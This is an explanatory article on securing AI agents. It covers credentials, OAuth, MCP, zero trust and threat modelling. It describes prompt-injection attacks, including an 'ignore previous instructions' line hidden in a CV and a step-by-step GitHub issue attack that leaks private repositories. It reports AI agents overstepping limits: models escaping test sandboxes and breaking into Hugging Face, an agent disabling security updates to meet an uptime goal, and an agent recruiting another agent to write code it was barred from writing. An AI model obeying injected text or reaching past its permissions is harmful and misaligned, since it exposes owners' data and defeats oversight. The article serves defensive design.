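# Security models for AI agents: zero trust, authentication that is off by default, and credentials in plaintext

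## What agents hold and how access is decided

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions for reading mail, editing files or running commands. Companies and individuals use agents to answer customers, change code and operate cloud services. These jobs require access that belongs to somebody, so the agent uses that person's credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service that a caller may use it. Agent security largely means keeping other people from using that access and limiting the damage when the agent misuses it. Most of its methods come from older parts of computer security. The main new difficulty is that text an agent reads while working can change what it does.

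### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small software company tells an agent to reply to a customer and fix the bug she reports. The owner gives this order through the control interface, which is the web page, port or API people use to instruct and configure the agent. If the interface has a login, the owner's password is the first credential used.

The agent framework is the software behind the interface that connects a model to its instructions, tools, memory and credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, calls this layer the harness and warns that isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs, because the harness doesn't isolate anything by itself. The framework combines the order with its standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it all to the model. The model usually runs on a provider's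 servers, so the framework also sends an API key that identifies the account.

The model returns text. When that text is a tool call, such as one to open the customer's message, the framework runs the tool. The model doesn't need to receive the mailbox token, because the framework can attach it after the model has named the action. But if the token is in a file that the agent's tools can open, a tool call can put it in the model's input.

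*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. The agent needs both to carry out the owner's order, since it has to read a message and some source code before it can edit the code and send a reply.

For the source code, the framework might use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In MCP's *Architecture* (2026), a host application (here the framework) creates clients, and each client communicates with exactly one server. The server offers tools, can run locally or remotely, and receives only the part of the conversation that the host passes to it. An MCP server for code typically makes its own calls to the company that hosts the repository, which involves another credential.

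| Step | Connection | Credential in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner gives the order | Owner to control interface | Password or session token, if the interface requires one |
| The framework calls the model | Framework to model provider | API key |
| The agent opens the message | Mail tool to mail service | OAuth access token for the mailbox |
| The agent requests the source code | MCP client to MCP server | Access token, if the server requires one |
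| The MCP server fetches the code | MCP server to code host | The server's own token or key |
| The agent tests its fix | Framework to local shell | None needed, but the tests can usually read any credentials in the shell's environment |
| The agent submits the fix and replies | Same connections as for reading | Tokens that also permit writing and sending |

So a one-sentence order can involve five or more credentials, and all but the first work whether or not the owner is present.

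### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization decides whether that caller may do what it asks. Web services report the two failures with different codes. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) assigns 401 to an expired, revoked or malformed token and 403 to a valid token with too few permissions. The official label of code 401 is "Unauthorized", although here it signals a failure of authentication. An agent whose token for the code host has expired can solve the problem with a new one, but if the token allows only reading and the agent tries to write, proving its identity again won't help.

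Either check can be absent while the other works. A control interface without authentication accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example of the opposite case, an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Such an assistant may authenticate correctly but still have far wider permissions than its job requires.

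### Passwords, keys and tokens

A password normally gives access to a whole account, and people used to give theirs to any program that needed access. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which the bearer token standard builds on, lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets more access than it needs, and the user can't limit how long that access lasts. To cut off one program, the user must change the password, which cuts off all the others. A break-in at any of these programs exposes the password and everything it protects.

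An API key is a long random string that a service issues for use by programs. The account owner can usually create a separate key for each program and delete it separately, which is better than sharing a password. But many keys never expire, and some carry the full rights of the account. OpenAI advises companies not to give agents long-lived or shared credentials, such as API keys and passwords.

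OAuth replaces the shared secret with a limited grant. Hardt's standard has four roles. In the example, the company's owner is the resource owner, the agent framework is the client, the mail service is the resource server, and an authorization server issues the tokens. It goes like this:

1. The framework sends the owner's browser to the authorization server.
2. The owner logs in there and approves the access that the framework has requested.
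3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the framework with a temporary code.
4. The framework exchanges the code for an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope (reading mail, say, but not deleting it) and a particular lifetime.
5. The framework presents the token with each request, and the mail service checks it.

The framework never sees the owner's password.

Access tokens can be short-lived. The sample response in Jones and Hardt gives a lifetime of one hour. To spare the owner an hourly login, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client uses to obtain new access tokens with the same scope or a narrower one. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the mail service, so fewer parties see it. However, a refresh token is more useful to a thief than a one-hour access token, because it may yield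 new access tokens until it expires or somebody revokes it. Some authorization servers also require the client to prove its identity when it uses a refresh token, but this offers less protection if the client's secret is stored in the same file as the token.

Access tokens are commonly bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in every way that any other possessor can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The service checks whether the token sent in a request is valid, but the token alone doesn't show whether the request came from the agent or from someone who copied the token. Ordinary API keys have the same property. Copies of these credentials turn up in log files, backups and chat transcripts. Because a copy works as well as the original, Jones and Hardt require encryption in transit and discourage putting tokens in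 web addresses, which servers often log.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses the same mechanism. Its *Authorization* (2026) defines a protected MCP server as the resource server. When a client sends a request without a token, the server returns a 401 and a pointer to the information the client needs to find the right authorization server. Each token must be for one specific MCP server, and a server must reject tokens meant for another, so that a token for the calendar doesn't also give access to the source code. A server also must not pass the tokens it receives to other services, which is why the table lists separate credentials for the MCP server and the code host.

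All of this is optional, however, so an MCP server that accepts requests from anyone can still conform to the protocol. Under the specification, local servers that communicate through the machine's standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead of using the OAuth procedure. That often means environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts.

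### Prompt injection

The checks described so far cover the request an agent sends, but not why the agent sent it. It may have sent the request because of something a stranger wrote.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 UK National Cyber Security Centre article by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In the software company's case, the customer's message could carry an instruction in the same way, and anyone can write to a support address.

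Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database can't interpret the contents as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and the developer's instructions, the owner's order and the customer's message are all part of that text. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

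Models get labels that mark where text comes from: the developer, the user, the model's own reasoning, or a tool. The model is supposed to treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the labels have that effect inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening, all of it labelled as user input. The classifiers still scored the passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning at 85 percent for reasoning and only 2 percent for user text. That case study used one small open model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send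 out data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifiers measured the least confusion about the source to 70 percent where they measured the most.

This is decent evidence that the labels are a weak boundary, and it fits David C's more abstract argument. Not every injection works, though. In one of the same paper's experiments, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against all but one model, while forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 percent. Models have improved since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes, though it also notes that the model is more prone than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. But these tests measure how often a model fails against the attacks the testers tried. A real attacker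 can keep rewording, whereas an access check should reject an invalid token however the request is worded.

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In ordinary programs this is a fixable bug, but David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should work on reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack. He suggests that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

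### The same key in other hands

Suppose the company's mailbox token belonged to a script that forwards invoices to an accountant. The script would follow the steps its developer wrote, in order. An agent works out its steps as it goes, which Kim and colleagues count among the main differences between agents and traditional software. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. A conventional program would more likely have stopped with an error message.

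The script also forwards content without interpreting it, so it handles an invoice containing the sentence "send me the customer list" like any other invoice. An agent's job includes reading messages, web pages and bug reports from strangers, and what it reads helps determine its next action.

A credential given to an agent can also become available to the programs and sub-agents it starts. To fix a bug, an agent may run a shell, a test suite and perhaps a newly downloaded library, any of which may inherit the credentials in the agent's environment. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out.

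An employee with the same key as an agent also improvises, reads mail from strangers and starts programs. OpenAI uses an example to show how the two differ. An agent that processes invoices discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask somebody. Conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing supports its task and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, the payment passes each technical check even though nobody has authorized the contract.

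Companies have long given employees more access than their jobs require and relied on their judgment to use it properly. People also make mistakes and fall for phishing, but they can stop and ask when unsure, and they work slowly enough that a colleague may notice a problem. An agent may continue where a person or a conventional program would have stopped, and it acts at the speed of software. The person or organization that deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does.

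### Two doors to the credentials

An outsider can use an agent's credentials without obtaining a copy of them, for example through the agent's control interface. Anyone who gets past the interface's login, or finds that it has none, can give the agent orders as its owner does and may also be able to change its configuration. They don't need to trick the model, because it will carry out their ordinary instructions.

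The other door is whatever the model reads. Here the attacker never has to connect to the agent. Sending an email is enough, or filing a bug report, or editing a web page that the agent will visit. Kim and colleagues call this the external adversary, the most constrained of the attackers they consider but a highly realistic one. (They also consider an attacker who already controls the agent's memory or model, which is more dangerous and less practical.)

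A login on the control interface only keeps unauthorized people from using that interface. It doesn't stop a hostile message sent to the company's support address. In that case, the owner has logged in properly, the mail tool has presented a valid token, and the message has arrived where customers' messages should. Only the agent's next action is left to check, and this is where zero trust applies. Zero trust is a security model that checks every request against policy, wherever the request comes from.

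## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of what a system holds, who might misuse it and how, and what would stop them. For an agent, this means identifying what the agent holds, who might want it, what untrusted text reaches the model, and what the agent can complete without anyone else's approval. A company that skips this work may put a strong login on the control interface but leave an administrator's key in a file that any tool can open.

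OpenAI recommends frameworks that security teams already use, such as STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat. It suggests thinking of the agent as an actor inside the company as well as a service that calls a model. It advises modelling one component at a time: the credentials, the environment the agent runs in, the points that enforce policy, and the tools.

### What the agent holds

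Suppose the small software company now runs its agent around the clock, as an assistant on a rented server. The server has a public internet address, and the owner gives orders through a web page on it. The framework, the tools and any tests the assistant runs all use one account on the server, so each can read the others' files. The assistant has access to:

- the company mailbox, where it can read every message and write to anyone
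- the private code repositories, where it can read everything and propose changes, although the code host won't merge a change until the owner approves it
- the cloud account that runs the company's product, through a key with administrator rights
- a paid model API, through a key with a spending limit of $500 a month.

The company is invented, but a busy owner could easily make each of these choices. An administrator's key, for example, saves the trouble of working out which permissions the assistant needs.

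For each credential, OpenAI suggests asking which services a thief could affect with it and which limits would reduce the damage. A credential often affects more services than its name suggests. Other services send password-reset links to the mailbox, so someone who can read it may be able to take over the company's account with its domain registrar, even though nobody connected the assistant to the registrar. The repositories may contain old passwords. The server's ability to connect to any address on the internet also belongs on the list, although it isn't a credential, because it provides a way to send data out.

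### Who might want it

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes that agents prove their identity with keys held in secure hardware. It tests the proposal against four adversaries: someone who controls text the agent reads, malicious code on the same machine, the operator of a hostile server, and someone who controls the software image of the cloud machine the agent runs on. All four are relevant to the assistant, but the list omits the agent itself and a stranger who reaches the control interface.

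The stranger has the easiest job. The server's address is public, and people constantly scan the internet for pages like the assistant's. If the page has no login, a stranger can tell the assistant to forward the mailbox. A login doesn't completely solve the problem, because a person with a valid login may still give an order they have no right to give. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners imagine an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

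The list of people whose text the assistant reads includes anyone who writes to the support address. It also includes the people who write the documentation and source code of outside libraries, which the assistant reads when it fixes bugs. Email is a realistic attack route. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

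Malicious code often arrives with a library. When the assistant downloads a library to run some tests, the library's install script runs with the assistant's permissions. The script can therefore open every key file the assistant can, without having to fool the model. Ganesan recounts how attackers have stolen developers' credentials this way.

A hostile server becomes a threat when something leads the assistant to connect to it, such as a link in an email or a recommendation for a new MCP server. If the assistant sends a bearer token with its request, the server's operator can use that token to access the real service.

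A compromised component is a part of the deployment that an attacker has taken over, such as the mail connector after a malicious update, or the image from which the hosting company set up the server. The owner meant it to have access, unlike a stray install script. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a customer support agent uses a third-party scheduling component that received broad access at start-up without a thorough review. An attacker who takes over the component can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request, because the agent still relies on permission decisions it stored earlier. The attacker can then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

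Every threat model also leaves out some adversaries, and it should list them. Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine, physical attacks on the secure hardware, a compromised identity provider (the service that vouches for users' logins), and a human approver who knowingly approves something harmful. The company might decide to trust the hosting provider's staff, who could probably read everything on the rented server. That may well be reasonable, but the owner should record the decision, because it will no longer be reasonable if the assistant starts to handle medical records, for example.

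### When the agent is the adversary

An agent can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. Sometimes it makes an error, like the coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file and leaked passwords. Sometimes it pursues its task in ways nobody authorized. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

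Capable models can go much further than that. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

Anthropic has measured a milder form of this behaviour. It tested its models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach, after deliberately weakening the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, compared with 39 percent for the older Claude Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

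Merely reaching outside the sandbox is more common. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models did.

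The drop from 39 percent to about 3 is large, and both evaluations are designed to tempt the model, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. They could also be higher, because Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Either way, the company's assistant is in a worse position than the models in these experiments, because its cloud key is already in a file it can open, while they had to cross a boundary, even if a weak one, to get the credentials.

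### The confused deputy

Several of these adversaries try to get the assistant to use its authority for them. The standard account of this problem, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), long predates language models. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for it to fill with debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler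 overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say which part of the system was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging information was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Making the compiler reject the name of the billing file wouldn't have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files, and some users might have had good reason to write to them. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own extra permission, and had no way to specify which one to use for which file.

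Tymshare first tried to fix this by adding a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler used only the customer's authority to write the debugging file, an attempt to overwrite the billing records would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the rules were already unwieldy. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

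He prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit their holder to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer who has no right to write to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for it, so the compiler doesn't need to check anything.

An agent is harder to secure than the compiler. The compiler received the file name in a fixed place, so a programmer could have made it treat that name as the customer's. An agent gets its owner's orders and strangers' text in one stream, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that models are bad at telling the two apart. Something outside the model therefore has to choose whose authority the agent uses. Letting the agent choose, as Tymshare let its programs do, fails in the cases that matter, when a piece of text has misled the model about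 who is asking.

### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a confused deputy built from ordinary parts. The researchers used the official MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting service, to connect an agent to an account with one public repository, a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The attack has four steps:

1. An outsider files an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository. On GitHub anyone can do this. The issue contains instructions aimed at an agent.
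2. The account's owner asks the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository.
3. The agent reads the issue, follows the instructions and opens the private repositories.
4. The agent puts what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change, in the public repository, where the outsider can read it.

In the demonstration, the agent disclosed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The researchers used demo repositories they had set up, so the disclosure proved that the attack works but exposed no real victim's data.

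The outsider was allowed to write an issue but not to read the private repositories, while the agent was allowed to do both. GitHub received requests with a valid token, and the token permitted each one. Invariant Labs concludes that the MCP server's code isn't at fault and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone by patching that code.

The agent ran in Claude Desktop, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, which removes this safeguard. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was new in May 2025 and is now several generations old. This particular text would probably work less often on current models. But the permissions that made the leak possible don't depend on the model, so the same thing could happen whenever an attacker finds wording that works.

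Invariant Labs recommends a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. A check outside the model compares the repository named in each tool call with the one named earlier, and stops the call if they differ. Invariant Labs offers software that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in recommending them, but a company could write the check itself. The effect is similar to that of Hardy's capabilities, because the session can use only the repository it started with, regardless of any instructions in that repository's text.

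In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as tokens. This should catch an agent that is about to publish a password, but it probably wouldn't have caught the salary or the travel plans, which don't look like credentials.

The one-repository rule would only partly protect the company's assistant, because the assistant has other ways to send data out. A quick test is whether an agent has what Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a short comment on the demonstration, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a means of sending information out. The GitHub agent had all three across its repositories. The assistant would have all three even if the company disconnected everything but the mailbox, which contains confidential letters, accepts messages from strangers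 and can send replies.

### What the agent can complete

The severity of such an attack depends on what the agent can finish without anyone's agreement. OpenAI describes this with three terms. The reachable surface is everything the agent could read, change or contact, including outside addresses it could send data to. The effective blast radius is the harm that could still happen with all the enforced controls working. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can finish before an independent person or system has to decide whether to allow it.

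Only enforced controls reduce the blast radius. If the assistant's instructions forbid it to delete databases, the blast radius stays the same, because the model can disregard the instructions. The owner's approval of code changes does count, since the code host enforces it (provided the assistant's token can't switch that setting off). For the assistant, the terms come out like this:

| Access | Reachable surface | Enforced control | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
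| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mailbox | All messages; sending to any address | None | Disclosure of any message; fraud in the company's name; takeover of accounts that send reset links here | Sends a customer's confidential data to a stranger |
| Private repositories | All source code; proposing changes | Owner must approve each merge | Disclosure of the code and any passwords in it; time lost on bad proposals | Copies all the code to an outside address |
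| Cloud account | Every server, database and backup | None | Loss or disclosure of all customer data; large bills | Deletes the product's database and its backups |
| Model API | Any paid request | $500 monthly limit | Up to $500 a month; an idle assistant once the money runs out | Spends the month's budget in one day |
| Rented server | All files and keys of the shared account; any internet address | None | Everything in the rows above | Copies every credential to someone else's machine |

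The server is the worst entry because it holds the keys to the others. A control on one kind of access can also leave another way around it. OpenAI illustrates this with an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent can still read sensitive records and disclose them through another permitted route. Even if the company required approval for outgoing mail, the assistant could still send the same text to a web address from the server's shell.

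It also helps to note which effects are reversible. Reading a file changes nothing on the server, but leaked contents can't be taken back. A deleted database can be restored if the company keeps a backup that the assistant's key can't access. Keeping one in a separate account would greatly reduce the damage listed in the cloud account's row, at little cost and without any change to the assistant.

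The next step is to trace the paths from untrusted text to serious effects and look for an independent boundary on each. OpenAI's example is a coding agent asked to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved library and disable a security test. The company's policies on libraries and repositories should block the unsafe changes, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but harmful changes don't reach the finished product.

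One path through the assistant leads from a customer's email to a code change, which requires the owner's approval. Another leads from the same email to the shell, then to the administrator's key, and then to the database. No step on this second path requires a second decision, so the company should start with it.

OpenAI also wants a threat model to list an owner for each important control and the events that will trigger a new review. A new tool or a wider permission would be an obvious trigger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a scenario without such reviews. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. Then an attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses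 and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.

### Four failure classes

Ganesan approaches the subject from the other end, starting from attacks that have already occurred. The paper examines five publicly analysed incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials, the GitHub demonstration among them, and finds four recurring failures:

- Ambient bearer secrets. The agent, the programs it starts and other code on the machine can all read the credentials, which then work from anywhere. The assistant's key files are a clear example.
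- In-agent controls. The safeguards run inside the process they are supposed to restrain, so whatever subverts the agent can subvert them too. In one group of incidents, settings files in a repository bypassed the prompts that asked users whether to trust it. The assistant has this problem wherever it relies on its written instructions.
- Over-broad scope. A credential permits much more than the task requires, or lasts much longer. Ganesan attributes the GitHub leak to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. The assistant's cloud key is at least as broad.
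- Missing attribution. Services can't distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorized it. The assistant's emails and code changes all appear under the owner's name.

This checklist is useful, and the assistant fails on every item, but the evidence for it is modest. Ganesan chose the incidents partly because they illustrated different mechanisms, so we can't infer from them how common each failure is. Ganesan also doesn't list missing attribution as a root cause of any of the five incidents. Attribution seems to matter more for noticing an attack than for preventing one. In the procurement scenario, for instance, the attacker acts under the agent's identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to detect the fraud.

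A company could also fix all four failures, so that the assistant's credentials are out of its reach, its controls run elsewhere, its permissions are narrow and every action has a name attached. If the control interface has no login, a stranger can still order the assistant to do anything those permissions allow. The four classes cover how the agent authenticates to other services, but not how people authenticate to the agent.

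Hardy's problem also remains. A customer's email might ask the assistant to send another customer's correspondence. The assistant's job is to read and answer mail, so its permissions aren't obviously too broad, but the action is wrong because of who asked for it. Ganesan accepts that an agent can still misuse the services it is permitted to use, either because someone controls what it reads or on its own initiative, and relies on narrow permissions to limit the damage.

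OpenAI's longer list of failures to test fills some of these gaps. It includes checks that authentication works as intended and that approved tools can't combine to produce an effect outside the task. It also covers runaway execution, in which an agent repeats an action until it disrupts a service or runs up a bill, and harmful text that persists in an agent's memory. If the assistant keeps notes between tasks, a hostile email that has no effect on Monday could still influence how the assistant uses the cloud account on Friday, so the company should list those notes as untrusted input too.

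## Choosing a security model: the case for zero trust

Once the threat model is written, the owner of the company's assistant can choose a security model, the general rule for deciding which requests to trust. There are at least six, and most deployments combine several.

### Six ways to decide what to trust

The oldest choice is a trusted network perimeter. A firewall or private network keeps outsiders away, and the machines inside accept each other's requests with few checks. Companies ran their offices this way for decades. The model assumes that attackers stay outside. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication, that once attackers get through the perimeter, nothing hinders them from moving between machines. A private network would still help the assistant by keeping strangers from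 its control page. But customers' emails get inside by design, and if the assistant obeys a hostile one, the resulting requests come from a trusted machine.

OpenClaw, a framework for AI assistants that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps, relies on a trusted operator instead. Its *Security trust model* draws one boundary around each gateway, the service that receives orders and sets policy for the tools. Each boundary contains a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message a tool-using agent shares its authority, so people who don't trust each other need separate gateways.

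This model's defaults assume that the main danger lies in who can give orders. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that on an ordinary installation the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. But the operator's agent may run shell commands on the host without asking for approval. OpenClaw also takes no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets around a policy, a login or a sandbox. Its developers expect manipulation. They put identity first, scope next and the model last, and they tell operators to limit the damage a manipulated model can do, but operators have to set most of those limits themselves. That is reasonable for someone whose agent reads only their own notes. The company's assistant, however, reads mail from the public, so people who aren't authorized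 to give it orders can still influence what it does.

Many people rely on the model's own resistance to manipulation, though few would defend doing so. An owner who gives an agent every permission and writes "never send out confidential data" in its instructions has chosen this approach, perhaps without noticing. It depends on the model recognising practically every attack. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, describes the mistake as treating an instruction like "always ask before deleting files" as an access control.

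Someone who runs a coding agent in a container and turns off all the approval prompts is relying on the sandbox alone, and assumes that nothing inside it can do harm outside. This may be nearly true of an agent that only edits a copy of the code, provided it can't escape the sandbox. OpenAI's models escaped theirs and got into Hugging Face. The assumption is false for an agent that answers customers' mail, because the sandbox has to let messages through and can't distinguish good ones from bad ones.

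Agents can also use permitted channels in ways the designer didn't expect. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) describes an agent that handles security incidents at Anthropic, where he is deputy chief information security officer. The agent could read production logs, post in the chat service Slack and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived, and asked another agent over Slack to write the fix. The second agent had permission to write code and wrote the fix. A person reviewed it before it went into production, as the rules required. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton concludes that an agent's hard boundaries have to cover its access to other agents.

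The owner can also withhold sensitive access altogether. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance come close to this position in their guidance of 1 May 2026, where they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This approach depends on the agent still being worth having without sensitive access, and on the owner being able to tell which access is sensitive, which isn't always obvious (a mailbox, for example, receives password-reset links). If both are true, this is the most reliable of the six approaches, since an agent can't leak a key it never had. Clinton objects that when security teams say no, employees connect agents anyway, and then nobody can monitor the agents or switch them off. He works for a company that sells agents, but the objection is plausible for a large organisation. It is weaker for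 a small company where the owner makes the decision and runs the agent.

Zero trust lets the agent keep some sensitive access but checks each use. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Five Eyes agencies recommend it for agents, and the agencies also recommend limiting agents' tasks. Zero trust assumes that someone can write down what the agent may do, and that the agent can't alter the component that applies those rules.

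The differences are easiest to see when the same attacks hit the assistant under each model:

| Model | A stranger finds the control page | A hostile email reaches the assistant | A thief copies the cloud key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network perimeter | The stranger can't connect from outside | Nothing checks what the assistant does next | The key works from anywhere |
| One trusted operator | The login refuses the stranger | The damage depends on which tools the owner has restricted | The key works from anywhere |
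| The model's resistance | The model can't tell the stranger from the owner | The model usually ignores the instructions | The key works from anywhere |
| Sandbox alone | The stranger can do whatever the sandbox permits | The email can cause whatever the sandbox permits | The key works from anywhere, unless the owner kept it out of the sandbox |
| Zero trust | The login refuses the stranger | Policy checks each resulting action, but may allow a harmful one | The key soon expires, or fails on another machine |
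| Withholding access | The stranger finds little to take | The email can cause little harm | There is no key to copy |

### The principles, applied to an agent

In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicized the case against trusting requests based on their network location. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". NIST published a reference text on the idea in 2020.

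Rose and colleagues describe zero trust as a set of guiding principles, not a single architecture. They apply it to "subjects", a term that covers applications and other non-human entities as well as people, so an agent fits without any change to the definition. Their main principles translate into requirements on the assistant like this:

| Principle in Rose and colleagues | Requirement on the assistant |
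| --- | --- |
| Location and ownership earn no trust | Services check the assistant's requests even though it runs on the company's own server |
| Protection belongs to resources, not network segments | The mailbox, each repository and each database have their own rules |
| An attacker is already present | The owner plans for a day when the model is following someone else's instructions, and keeps backups where the assistant can't delete them |
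| Only subjects that need a resource get access to it | A task that answers customers gets the mailbox and not the cloud key |
| Authentication and authorization are separate steps | The assistant has its own identity, and proving it doesn't settle what the assistant may do |
| Each access request gets a fresh evaluation, including the requester's security posture | Permission to read one message doesn't carry over to sending another, and a change to the assistant's software prompts a new look |

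The last row is the hardest to apply. A laptop's security posture includes things like whether the owner has installed the latest updates. An agent can run the right software and still be unsafe because of an email it just read, so it would make sense to extend posture to include what the agent has read. For example, after opening a stranger's message, the assistant could lose the right to write to new addresses until the task ends.

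### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for using zero trust with agents goes roughly as follows:

1. Agents read text that attackers can write.
2. A model's defences against such text are probabilistic, so they sometimes fail.
3. A valid credential doesn't show that anyone intended the action it is used for.
4. So the checks that decide whether an action goes ahead must sit outside the model and apply to each request.

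The first premise is true of most useful agents but not all. Clinton starts his risk reviews by asking what untrusted content an agent takes in. If it takes in none, he considers the risk specific to agents close to zero. He puts the incident agent in this group because it reads only Anthropic's own logs and Slack. It may not quite belong there, since logs often record text that outsiders typed. The company's assistant is clearly outside the group.

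Some arithmetic shows why the second premise matters. Suppose a model stops 99 percent of independent attempts. The chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. The attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts. If the model stops 99.9 percent instead, the attacker's chance reaches 63 percent after 1,000 attempts, and sending 1,000 emails is easy.

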